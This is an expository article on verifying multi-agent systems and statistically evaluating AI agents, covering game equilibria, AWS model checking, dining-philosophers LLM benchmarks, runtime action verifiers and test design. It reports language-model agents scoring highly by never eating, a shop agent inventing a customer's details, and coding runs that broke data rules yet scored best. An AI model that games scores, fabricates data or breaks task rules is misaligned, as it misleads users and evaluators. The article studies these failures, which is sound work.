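The property "both robots eventually cross" holds in every equilibrium with deterministic strategies, even though it fails in some runs and neither robot can force it alone. If A's strategy left it stuck, A could do better by doing the opposite of whatever B does in the first round. Either A would cross immediately, or B would cross and leave the aisle free for A. A's original strategy therefore wasn't part of an equilibrium, and the same argument applies to B. The property "A crosses before B" holds in some equilibria but not in others.

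This result does not guarantee that real robots will cross. Two robots with identical deterministic programs will make the same move every round and stay stuck. Either one would benefit from a different program, but a robot can't switch programs just because a better one exists. Rational verification is informative only if something, such as learning or a competent designer, brings the agents close to an equilibrium. Its conclusions also depend on the preferences in the model, so the argument above no longer applies if A's owner is a competitor who gains from delaying B.

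A Nash equilibrium can also rest on an implausible threat. Suppose B reaches the aisle first and can enter or give way, and A's strategy is to block the far end forever if B enters. Each robot would like to cross first, but would rather cross second than not at all. B does best to give way, which lets A cross first, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if B did enter, A would do better to let it through, because blocking the aisle would prevent A from crossing too. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (2026) describes the standard remedy, the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the strategies must form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, even after an agent has deviated. The only such equilibrium here is for B to enter and A to let it pass. For robots with fixed programs, however, ruling out the threat may be a mistake,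 because a robot programmed to block the aisle will do so whether or not this helps it.

Some systems have no equilibrium. Suppose a guard robot and an intruder each choose one of two aisles. The guard succeeds if they choose the same aisle, and the intruder succeeds if they don't. Whatever fixed choices they make, one of them can do better by switching. Every property then holds in "all equilibria" simply because there are none, so an engineer should first check that at least one exists.

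When the agents' goals are temporal logic formulas, deciding whether a property holds in some or all Nash equilibria can take doubly exponential time. For an input of size n, the running time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 65,536 for n = 4 and more than 4 billion for n = 5. Simpler goals, such as never entering a certain set of states, make the task easier.

It can also help to check proposed strategies instead of searching for all equilibria. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) studies this task for systems with chance events and a fixed number of rounds. An algorithm can check whether given strategies are subgame-perfect using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Checking whether they form a Nash equilibrium can take exponential time, even though this is the weaker requirement. With a fixed number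 of rounds, strategies are subgame-perfect if no agent can gain by changing a single move at any point, so the algorithm can test the moves one by one. A Nash equilibrium may contain bad moves at points that the agents never reach, so the algorithm has to check whether any agent could exploit them by changing its whole strategy.

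## What a passed logical check leaves unknown

The quarter-speed version of the aisle passed its deadlock check even though its robots took four times as long to cross. Engineers who verify large commercial systems also find that a system can pass a logical check and still be slow.

### Speed, cost and overload

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has used model checking since 2011. In *Formal Methods Only Solve Half My Problems* (2022), Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who values such techniques, says he thinks they solve at most half of his problems because they mostly deal with safety and liveness. A designer also has to know how long customers will wait, what the service will cost to run, and how it will behave under overload. His teams answer these questions with prototypes, equations and simulations. But prototypes take too long to build when a team is still comparing designs, equations become difficult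 for complex systems, and simulation results can depend heavily on the assumptions. Brooker would like a single tool that checks a model and also predicts its performance. Logics with probabilities and costs partly meet this need.

Overload can make a system useless even if its logic is correct. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes how, when a server slows down for a moment, some of its clients stop waiting and resend their requests, which slows the server further.

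Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second, in order of arrival, and its clients send 80. A client that gets no answer within a second repeats the request, up to two more times. If the server pauses for two seconds, the queue becomes so long that requests wait more than a second, and soon the clients are sending every request three times. The server now receives 240 requests a second, so the queue grows by 140 every second, even though the pause is over. After ten minutes the queue holds about 84,000 requests, and a new one waits 14 minutes. The server can't catch up until the clients cut their new requests from 80 a second to fewer than 34.

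If the queue has enough room, the system still satisfies "every request eventually gets an answer" and never deadlocks. It would fail a requirement with a deadline, but Newcombe and colleagues considered strict deadlines unrealistic for AWS because the underlying disks, networks and operating systems don't guarantee response times. Customers can tolerate very short slow periods, but in 2015 the team knew of no feasible way to predict long ones from a model.

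*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, a later account by Brooker and Desai, calls these failures *metastable*, meaning that the system stays in a bad state after the original trigger has gone. Brooker and Desai rank such failures among the most important causes of cloud outages. AWS engineers now also use some of their formal models for simulations, which can estimate how waiting times are distributed, but Brooker and Desai say the tools are still at an early stage. Brooker helped write all three accounts, so they reflect one company's experience.

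### Avoiding deadlock by doing nothing

A multi-agent system can pass a safety check without doing its task. For example, robots that never leave their chargers never collide, and dining philosophers who never pick up a fork never deadlock. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) found that a group of agents can get a high score without eating anything.

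In the experiment, copies of the same language model played all the philosophers at a table. On each turn, a philosopher could pick up or put down a fork, eat, or think, which left the forks where they were. A run lasted five rounds, with one turn per philosopher in each, but ended early as a deadlock if every philosopher held one fork and was waiting for the other. This definition of deadlock is looser than the usual one, since a philosopher could still have put its fork down. The main experiment had seven conditions: six language models and a further-trained version of one of them. Each condition had 30 runs at each table size (5, 10 and 15 philosophers), for 630 runs in total.

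The score for each run was

reward = 1.0 × no deadlock + 0.5 × throughput − 0.3 × unevenness − 0.1 × idleness

"No deadlock" is 1 if the run avoided deadlock and 0 if it didn't. Throughput is the number of meals divided by the number of scheduled turns, unevenness is the variance in meals between philosophers, and idleness is the share of actions spent thinking. These were the results for five philosophers:

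| Language model | Mean reward | Runs that deadlocked | Meals per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.866 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.848 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.827 | 17% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.676 | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.454 | 53% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.128 | 87% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, further trained | 0.092 | 90% | 0.2 |

Mistral-Small came third with no meals. It avoided deadlock in 25 of its 30 runs, which added 0.833 to its average score. Throughput and unevenness were both zero because there were no meals, and a little thinking lowered the score by 0.006, to 0.827.

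The formula also gives the philosophers little reason to eat. A meal takes three turns, one for each fork and one for eating, so nobody can eat twice in five rounds. If all five eat, the bonus is only 0.1. If just one eats, the group gains 0.02 for throughput but loses 0.048 for unevenness, so it would have scored higher with no meals. Two or three meals also score lower than none, so eating raises the score only when at least four philosophers eat.

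In a smaller experiment, the software couldn't read any of the actions a DeepSeek model chose, so the model's philosophers did nothing and scored 1.0 in all nine settings. These scores resulted from a problem with the set-up and aren't evidence of how well the model can coordinate.

These results show a flaw in one scoring formula. A property with a deadline, such as "every philosopher eats within five rounds", would have exposed it, because Mistral-Small would have failed that property in all 30 runs.

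### Blocking unsafe actions

Some systems check actions while they run, using a verifier that blocks any proposed action that breaks a rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agents built on language models and highlights one in which a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Even so, in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, a gap the survey calls the *verifier tax*.

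The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), used 165 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Two fairly small language models attempted each task three times in each of three set-ups, making 2,970 runs in total. In the first set-up, the agent acted without a verifier. In the second, a verifier applied general checks, and in the third it also had the company's rules. The verifier was the same language model as the agent with different instructions, so its approval was a judgement rather than a proof.

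The 94% figure comes from one language model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the shop tasks:

| GPT-OSS-20B on shop tasks | Tasks completed | Completed without breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Verifier with the company's rules | 21.5% | 0.6% |

The rate of safe completion was just as low without a verifier, so blocking didn't cause the low rate. Across both language models and both kinds of task, the rate ranged from 0% to 2.6% without a verifier and from 0% to 4.7% with the rule-based one. Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" mainly to mean the extra computation. Agents with verifiers processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as those without.

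The most common violation on the shop tasks was making up a customer's details. In one run, a customer was reluctant to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The simulated shop accepted this and opened an account. The survey suggests that agents invent details to get around a block, but this run had no verifier. A verifier could have followed its instructions perfectly and still approved the search, because it was told to approve every tool that searches for a customer. Agents need those tools to establish who the customer is.

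Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the verifier-tax finding as very low, since it comes from one study that nobody has replicated. They also describe Agent-C, which makes the language model generate a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the task completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. Enforcing rules therefore doesn't have to reduce task completion. But a rule about single actions can't guarantee that the agent has a permitted way to finish, so engineers need to check that separately.

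### When the model differs from the system

A logical check can also pass because the model differs from the real system. The model may make a false assumption or leave out something that can happen, or the finished code may depart from the design. AWS engineers who learn about model checking usually ask how they can know that the code matches the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues answer, "we do not know." They still consider the check worthwhile, because correct code is very unlikely to come from a broken design.

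Verifying the code itself narrows this gap but does not close it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems whose code came with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications.

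One server relied on a single network read to return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. Another system relied on the network being reliable but used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived twice, the second copy could overwrite newer data. Two of the bugs in the tools were in a way worse, because they could cause a verifier to accept incorrect programs.

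A check of one component also provides little information about the others. Newcombe and colleagues describe how an engineer verified the replication and recovery design of DynamoDB, an AWS database. In October 2025, DynamoDB failed and set off a disruption in Northern Virginia that lasted more than 14 hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) traces the failure to a hidden defect in the software that manages the database's network addresses. Customers lost access even though the outage doesn't cast doubt on the earlier proof of the replication design.

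AWS has a tool called PObserve that compares logs from real systems with the formal model. It can reveal where the code differs from the design, but only in runs that have happened.

### The cleaning robot

In *Assurance of Agent Systems*, a University of Otago discussion paper, Winikoff (2010) argues that verification alone is too narrow a basis for trusting an agent system. His example is a robot that explores the cells of a grid, picks up the rubbish it finds and drops it in a bin.

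Winikoff first gives an informal proof that the robot eventually cleans the whole grid. The proof assigns a number to the remaining work. If no cell holds more than three pieces of rubbish, each unexplored cell counts as 4. If the robot looks at a cell and finds two pieces, the cell then counts as 2. Picking them up lowers the count to 1, because each carried piece counts as half, and dropping them in a bin lowers it to 0. Every action except moving lowers the total, and the robot never moves twice in a row, so the total must reach zero.

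The proof looks convincing, but it assumes that there is a bin and that the robot's beliefs match the world. Someone might drop litter in a cell after the robot has looked there. Winikoff ran the program with false beliefs and saw several kinds of failure:

- If the robot believes a dirty cell is clean, it never goes back, and it stops with rubbish still on the grid.
- If it believes a clean cell is dirty, it tries to pick up the missing rubbish forever.
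- If it believes a cell holds one piece and picks up two, it concludes that −1 pieces remain. The program happens to use −1 for "unknown", so the robot looks again and recovers by luck.
- If it picks up three pieces instead of one, it gets −2, which the program can't handle.

The requirement itself can also be wrong. "The robot eventually cleans the grid" is too weak, because the owner wants it done reasonably soon. How soon is reasonable depends on the amount of rubbish, so Winikoff suggests comparing the robot's route with the best possible one. The same requirement is too strong if a blocked path makes a cell unreachable. Asking the robot to succeed "where possible" is better, but success may be possible without the agent knowing how to achieve it. For example, if a prize is behind one of two doors and an agent may open only one, opening the right door wins the prize, but the agent can't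 know which door that is. Requirements that account for these cases are harder to write and probably harder to verify, and translating them into logic can introduce errors.

Winikoff also points out that software bugs are only one source of danger. He cites Donald MacKenzie's analysis of about 1,100 computer-related accidental deaths up to 1992. Poor interaction between people and computers caused more than 90% of them, and software bugs caused no more than 3%. These figures are old and aren't specific to agent systems, but they show how much can go wrong outside the program.

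He proposes a chain of comparisons between testing and proof, each changing only one thing, rather than relying on testing instead of proof. For the robot, he began with random tests of the program. A hundred tests found two of the four kinds of error that can occur when there is a bin, and 1,000 tests found all four. He then ran the program from every starting position on a two-by-two grid, within set limits on the amount of rubbish. These 35,840,000 runs took about 44 minutes and found the same four kinds. Finally, he searched an abstract model in the same way. The model failed for the same underlying reasons, and the failures disappeared once he required a bin and no false initial beliefs. This supports the proof on small grids, and the proof extends the result to larger ones.

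### Runs that no test will sample

A proof or an exhaustive search can find faults that testers would be very unlikely to see. When the AWS engineer checked DynamoDB's recovery design, the model checker found a sequence of failures and repairs that could lose customers' data. The shortest version had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had missed it, and the engineer was convinced that more reviews and testing would not have found it.

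In another AWS project, testing took months to reveal a bug. An engineer spent two weeks learning the modelling language and writing a model, and the model checker then found the bug in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a repair, but the checker showed that the bug could still occur another way. A second repair passed the check. These are success stories from engineers who favour the method, and they don't show how often model checking finds nothing useful.

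Fonseca and colleagues provide more independent evidence. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found none in the verified protocols themselves, the rules by which the machines coordinate. Mature unverified systems are known to have many protocol bugs. The study covered only three systems, but their proofs seem to have worked where their assumptions held.

Proofs are also easier to combine than tests. Winikoff considers a goal with two parts that an agent achieves in sequence. Testing the two parts separately gives little evidence about the whole, because the first part may leave the agent in a situation that the tests of the second never covered. If the proof for the first part shows that it always creates the conditions assumed in the proof for the second, the two proofs together cover the whole goal.

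Exhaustive search can even answer some questions about performance. Winikoff measured how far the cleaning robot travelled from each of 57,344 starting positions on the small grid, this time with the robot holding no false beliefs. The average distance was 6.18 cells, and the longest was 26, from only four of the starting positions. A random sample of 1,000 starting positions would have had about a 7% chance of including any of those four.

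## Designing a hypothesis test of performance

Engineers usually have to measure performance from a sample of runs. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises settling the design before collecting any data, because early choices limit what the results can support. The usual order is:

1. Choose a main metric.
2. State the null hypothesis and the smallest difference that would matter.
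3. Decide what counts as one observation.
4. Compute how many observations the test needs.
5. Choose the test.
6. Carry out the runs.
7. Report the size of the difference with a confidence interval.

As an example, suppose a warehouse operator has a simulator and wants to know whether a new traffic rule would reduce congestion.

### The metric and the smallest difference that matters

The operator picks congestion delay, the share of travel time that robots lose because of other robots, as the main metric. The operator can also report energy use and late deliveries, but shouldn't make either the main metric after seeing the results. Someone who measures ten things and reports the best one will often find an improvement that isn't real.

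The metric has to match how people will use the system. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one programming agent solved 34.4% of its tasks in a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. The 52.9% matters to a user who can check the answers and retry, while the 15.5% matters to one who needs the same task to succeed every time.

It is also best to decide in advance how to treat runs that break the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. In their main experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's data rules, and those 10 produced the seven highest scores.

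The operator's null hypothesis is that mean congestion delay is the same under both traffic rules. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends defining the smallest difference that matters as the smallest change that would alter the engineering decision. Suppose the operator would switch rules for a reduction of 3 percentage points. Recording that threshold before the test makes it harder to call a reduction of half a percentage point a success.

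### What counts as one observation

A simulated run with 100 robots produces 100 congestion figures, but they aren't independent. When two robots block an aisle, all the robots behind them lose time too. Krishnamachari's example is a simulated network that carries a million packets. If they all come from one run, the experimenter has observed one experimental unit a million times. Treating the packets as a million independent observations is called *pseudoreplication*, and it can make a confidence interval far too narrow.

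The *design effect* measures the damage. With *k* agents in each run, it is

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ

where ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, is 0 if agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs, and 1 if they are identical. With 100 robots and a ρ of just 0.05, the design effect is 5.95. The 100 robots then give about as much information as 17 independent ones, and an interval that ignores this is 2.4 times too narrow.

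The same problem affects agents built on language models. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) made groups of eight agents from one language model and gave each agent a private brief about a budget decision. Some groups discussed the budget for 30 rounds, and others never talked. The agents also answered a short personality questionnaire at the start and the end. The answers changed more in the groups that talked, by about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale, even though the questions had nothing to do with the budget.

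Agents that did a similar amount of writing alone showed roughly three-quarters of the extra change, so conversation wasn't the only cause. The remaining gap was not statistically significant. The measured correlation within groups was also modest. The largest design effect was 1.91, and some estimates of ρ were slightly below zero. But an evaluator can't know beforehand that the correlation will be small, so Zheng and colleagues treat each group as one observation.

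The usual solution is to summarize each run by a single number, such as its mean congestion delay, and apply the test to those numbers, so extra robots in a run don't count as extra observations.

### Shared tasks, shared seeds and pairing

Runs can also depend on one another, most often because they repeat the same tasks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 language models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so repeating a problem added little information.

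An interval calculated as if the 495 attempts were independent is about half as wide as it should be for predicting how a model will do on new problems, because it leaves out the variation due to which problems the test happens to contain. The same interval is about twice as wide as it should be for measuring performance on exactly these 99 problems, because it includes fixed differences in difficulty as noise. With intervals that grouped attempts by problem, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate.

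For new problems, the variance of a score is

(B + W/R) / N

where N is the number of problems and R the number of attempts at each. B is the variance in success rates between problems, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same problem. More attempts reduce only W/R, while more problems reduce everything. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low randomness setting, and repetition would probably help more at a higher one. For the warehouse, floor plans are like problems: 20 runs on each of five floor plans provide a lot of evidence about those five, but not much about a sixth.

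A *seed* is the starting value for a program's random numbers, and runs that share one may share much of their set-up. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) studies groups of language-model agents in 36 combinations of model, topic and seed. It used only three seeds, and each fixed the agents' starting opinions and much of the network between them. The paper therefore warns that its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

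Comparing two systems can take fewer runs if both are tested under the same conditions. If the operator runs both traffic rules with the same seed, the orders and breakdowns are the same, and subtracting one result from the other removes much of the variation they cause. If the paired results have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the mean difference is 1 − *r* times what it would be with independent runs, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed. The simulator should draw orders and robot decisions from separate streams of random numbers. Otherwise, one extra decision under the new rule changes every later order, and the two runs no longer match.

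The tasks in a pair must also match in substance. Jarmak planned an experiment in which one system would receive a modified copy of the code and the other the original, but rejected the pairing because the tasks shared only a name. A paired test also requires a record of which results belong together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept results for individual tasks but did not link them across conditions. This ruled out paired tests on 5,000 tasks, so the comparison relied on three run averages.

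Real systems can also change during an experiment, so Krishnamachari recommends running the versions in random order. If the old rule is always run in the morning and the new rule in the afternoon, the test can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the time of day.

### How many runs

Repeated runs of one agent can differ by more than the improvements that developers hope to detect. The ten passes through 500 programming tasks described earlier come from a study by Bjarnason and colleagues. They tested 12 combinations of three language models, two control programs and two randomness settings in this way, collecting 60,000 trajectories, the records of single attempts at a task. The scores of each combination's best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

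One of the settings was *temperature* 0, at which a language model should always choose the most likely next piece of text, making every pass identical. But rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences, and the standard deviation between passes was 1.0 to 1.8 points. In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 pieces of text before its outputs diverged. It went on to "search for" a piece of code in one attempt and to "check" the source code in the other. It then ran different first commands, and only one attempt solved the task.

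The number of passes needed to compare two agents follows from a short calculation. Here a whole pass through the 500 tasks is one observation, and papers usually call it a run. Suppose scores vary between runs with standard deviation *s*, and each agent gets *n* runs. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*). A test at the 5% level detects a difference when the observed one is more than z_a = 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is *d*, 80% of observed differences will be larger than *d* minus z_b = 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power, *d* must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors:

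*d* = (z_a + z_b) × *s*√(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2(z_a + z_b)² *s*² / *d*²

The median *s* in the study was 1.5 points. Detecting a difference of 2 points requires 2 × 7.85 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, or about 9, runs per agent. Detecting a difference of 1 point requires about 36, since halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per agent to detect 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
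|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points (lowest observed) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 points (median) | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 1.8 points (highest observed) | 51 | 13 | 3 |

The formula assumes that *s* is already known. One run per agent gives no information about *s*, so the "1" in the table isn't a usable design. When *s* has to be estimated from the same data, 9 runs give about 76% power, and reaching 80% takes 10. These numbers also apply only to differences on the same 500 tasks. An agent that is better on those may not be better on others.

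If a pilot study for the warehouse gives *s* = 3 points, the operator needs 16 runs per rule to detect a reduction of 3 points with separate seeds for each rule. Jarmak cites a recommendation of at least 20 pilot runs, but even 20 leave *s* so uncertain that the true requirement could be anywhere from 10 to 34 runs per rule, so planning some extra runs is sensible. Calculating power afterwards from the observed difference doesn't help, because it mostly restates the p-value.

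Many comparisons use far fewer runs than this. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and language model 52 times each. When they compared two agents on the same language model using the average of three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the largest differences they saw between such agents would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated every configuration 30 times, and the best reasoning method on one set of questions beat its closest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs.

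In a smaller case described by Jarmak, one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054, mostly because it led by 0.300 on a single task. After three new runs of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the lead on that task was zero.

### Choosing the test

The choice depends mainly on the type of result and on whether the two systems faced the same tasks or seeds.

| Result of each run | Separate tasks or seeds | Same tasks or seeds |
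|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fisher's exact test | McNemar's test |
| Score | Welch's t-test or a permutation test | Paired t-test or paired permutation test |

*Fisher's exact test* holds the total number of failures fixed and computes the probability that chance would divide them at least as unevenly between the two systems. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used it to compare two language models. With the larger model, 12 of 156 runs failed to deliver a usable program that followed the rules, compared with 6 of 156 with the smaller model (p = 0.22).

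*McNemar's test* uses only the pairs in which one system passes and the other fails. If the systems are equally good, each such pair is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. Suppose the operator tries both traffic rules in 40 scenarios and counts a run as a pass if every order leaves on time. The old rule passes 28 and the new one 35. Their results differ in nine scenarios, and the new rule passes eight of those. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven 3.9% of the time, so the p-value is 0.039. Fisher's test on the same totals gives 0.10 because it ignores the pairing.

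For small samples, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a less cautious variant called *mid-p*, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. Here it gives 0.021. When there are many disagreements, a simple formula is enough. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) applied two marking schemes to the same 2,250 tutoring dialogues. In 949 cases only the lenient scheme gave a pass, and in 67 only the strict one did. The test statistic is (949 − 67)² / (949 + 67) = 765.7, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

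*Welch's t-test* compares two averages without assuming that the two systems have equal variances. Suppose 16 runs of the old rule have a mean congestion delay of 25.0% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and 16 runs of the new rule have a mean of 21.5% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard error of the difference is √(3.2²/16 + 2.4²/16) = 1.0 point. The observed difference of 3.5 points is 3.5 times the standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.002.

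A *permutation test* doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. If the rules were equivalent, the labels "old" and "new" would be arbitrary, so the test recalculates the difference for every way of assigning them and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed one. Zheng and colleagues used this test for their groups of agents. In one scenario, all eight groups that talked changed more than any of the five that didn't talk. There are 1,287 ways to choose eight groups out of 13, and only the actual one gives such a large difference, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. With three runs of each system, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Even if every new score is higher than every old one, swapping the labels gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20 = 0.10.

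Comparing more systems produces more false positives. Comparing every pair of five traffic rules takes ten tests. If none of the rules differed, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. *Holm's method* corrects for this by sorting the p-values. With three tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05, and the method stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Arawjo's simulations support using more complex corrections that lose less power when the comparisons share data.

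The operator should also fix the number of runs in advance, because checking the p-value after every run and stopping once it drops below 0.05 raises the false-positive rate. Sequential tests, described later, allow early stopping without this problem.

### Reporting an interval

Krishnamachari recommends giving the size of the effect first and the p-value last. The operator could write that the new rule reduced congestion delay by 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 5.5, over 16 simulated runs per rule. The interval excludes zero, so the new rule probably helps, but it includes values below 3, so the reduction may be smaller than the operator wanted.

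Pass rates need more care in small samples. The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. For 19 passes in 20 runs it extends from 85% to 105%, which is impossible. The *Wilson interval* instead includes each possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, using the standard error that this true rate would produce. With observed rate *p*, *n* runs and z = 1.96, its limits are

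[*p* + z²/2*n* ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*²)] / (1 + z²/*n*)

The Wilson interval for 19 passes in 20 is 76% to 99%. For the 6 late deliveries in 20 from the earlier example, it is 15% to 52%, slightly narrower than the exact interval of 12% to 54%. The exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage, while the Wilson interval's coverage stays close to 95% but can fall a little below. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for single pass rates based on 15 to 100 items.

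Sources disagree somewhat about the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data. Krishnamachari recommends it as the default for performance data in computer science, but cautions about using it with fewer than about eight runs. Arawjo advises against it below 100 items, because most versions gave intervals that were too narrow in simulations. The simulations covered pass rates and bounded scores, so they don't show whether the bootstrap is suitable for waiting times. Jarmak cites an experiment on learning agents in which a bootstrap test with fewer than ten runs had a false-positive rate of about 10% instead of 5%. Welch's test came closer to 5%, so it is the safer choice when there are few runs.

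### When the test finds no difference

The larger language model failed 12 times (7.7%) and the smaller one 6 times (3.8%). The two models might be equally reliable, but the p-value of 0.22 doesn't establish this, and the larger one might fail much more often. Combining the two Wilson intervals puts its failure rate between 1.5 percentage points lower and 9.5 points higher than the smaller model's.

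*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large. The evaluator tests it with two one-sided tests, one in each direction. If both reject at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. Krishnamachari asks for the 95% interval to lie inside it, which is stricter.

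The choice of margin can decide whether two conditions count as equivalent. *MisconceptDialogue* compared 15 pairs of experimental conditions and found all 15 equivalent within 10 points, but only three within 5. For one pair, the difference was 2.1 points with a 90% interval from −2.0 to 6.2, which fits within the 10-point margin but not the 5-point one. Someone who picks the margin after seeing the intervals can therefore get either result for 12 of the pairs.

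Many claims of equivalence have no margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original and found no numerical margin stated in advance for any of them.

Similar scores can also hide a lot of disagreement. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths questions. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but about 9% of the questions went from right to wrong between the versions and about 9% from wrong to right. With *D* as the share of questions on which they disagree and *m* as the margin, the number of questions needed is roughly

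(z_a + z_b)² *D* / *m*²

Singh uses z_a = 1.64 and z_b = 0.84 and calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 questions. Singh describes this as 80% power, but both one-sided tests have to succeed, so the power is about 60% even if the versions are truly equal. For 80% power, z_b should be 1.28, which raises the number of questions to about 3,800.

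## What a good performance result leaves unknown

The warehouse operator's 16 runs gave good evidence that the new traffic rule reduces congestion, but much less about whether robots can deadlock under it. If a deadlock occurred in one run in 1,000, 16 runs would include no deadlock 98% of the time.

### Similar averages, different deadlock rates

An average can hide deadlocks even when they are common. Before the experiment in which one model scored well without eating, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem in *DPBench*. Copies of the same model played all five philosophers. At each step, a philosopher could grab its left fork, grab its right fork, release its forks, or wait. A philosopher holding two forks ate automatically and then put them back. A run lasted at most 30 steps.

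In simultaneous play, all five chose at once, and if two reached for the same fork, the one with the lower number got it. In sequential play, they moved in a fixed order, and each saw the results of the moves before its own. For comparison, another group chose its moves at random.

A run counted as a deadlock if every fork was in use and nobody held two. As in the later experiment, this is looser than the usual definition. The benchmark also counts time-outs as deadlocks, so the rates below may include both. These are the results for simultaneous play:

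| Agents | Runs | Deadlock rate | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0.146 |
| Random moves | 30 | 13% | 0.303 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 ate at almost the same rate, and a t-test finds no significant difference between them (p ≈ 0.86). But GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of its 20 runs and Grok in 14, a difference that is significant on Fisher's exact test (p ≈ 0.01). Both p-values were calculated here from the published figures. The t-test doesn't show that the average rates are equal, since the 95% interval for their difference runs from about −0.10 to 0.11. The deadlock result is weaker than it looks, because this pair stands out among 15 possible pairs and the difference would not be significant after correcting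 for that many comparisons.

The contrast between Grok and the random group is clearer. Grok ate significantly more meals (p ≈ 0.003, by the same kind of calculation) but deadlocked about five times as often (p < 0.001). Someone who tested only the number of meals would choose Grok, because meals eaten before a deadlock still count fully toward the average.

The time-outs matter more in sequential play. Four of the six groups never deadlocked there, but Claude did in 60% of its runs and Grok in 25%. In the logs, Claude's philosophers spent about 36% of their actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini's, and their runs ended in standoffs at the step limit, which are not deadlocks by a strict definition.

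According to the paper's main text, a run times out if it ends before every philosopher has eaten a target number of meals, but this doesn't fit all the published numbers. Gemini's sequential runs averaged fewer than two meals for the whole group, so in most of them some philosophers ate nothing, yet its deadlock rate was 0%. An appendix describes a time-out as a run without progress, which may be closer to the rule actually used.

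Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, still in simultaneous play:

| Change | Deadlock rate | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.146 |
| Instructions don't mention a goal | 100% | 0 |
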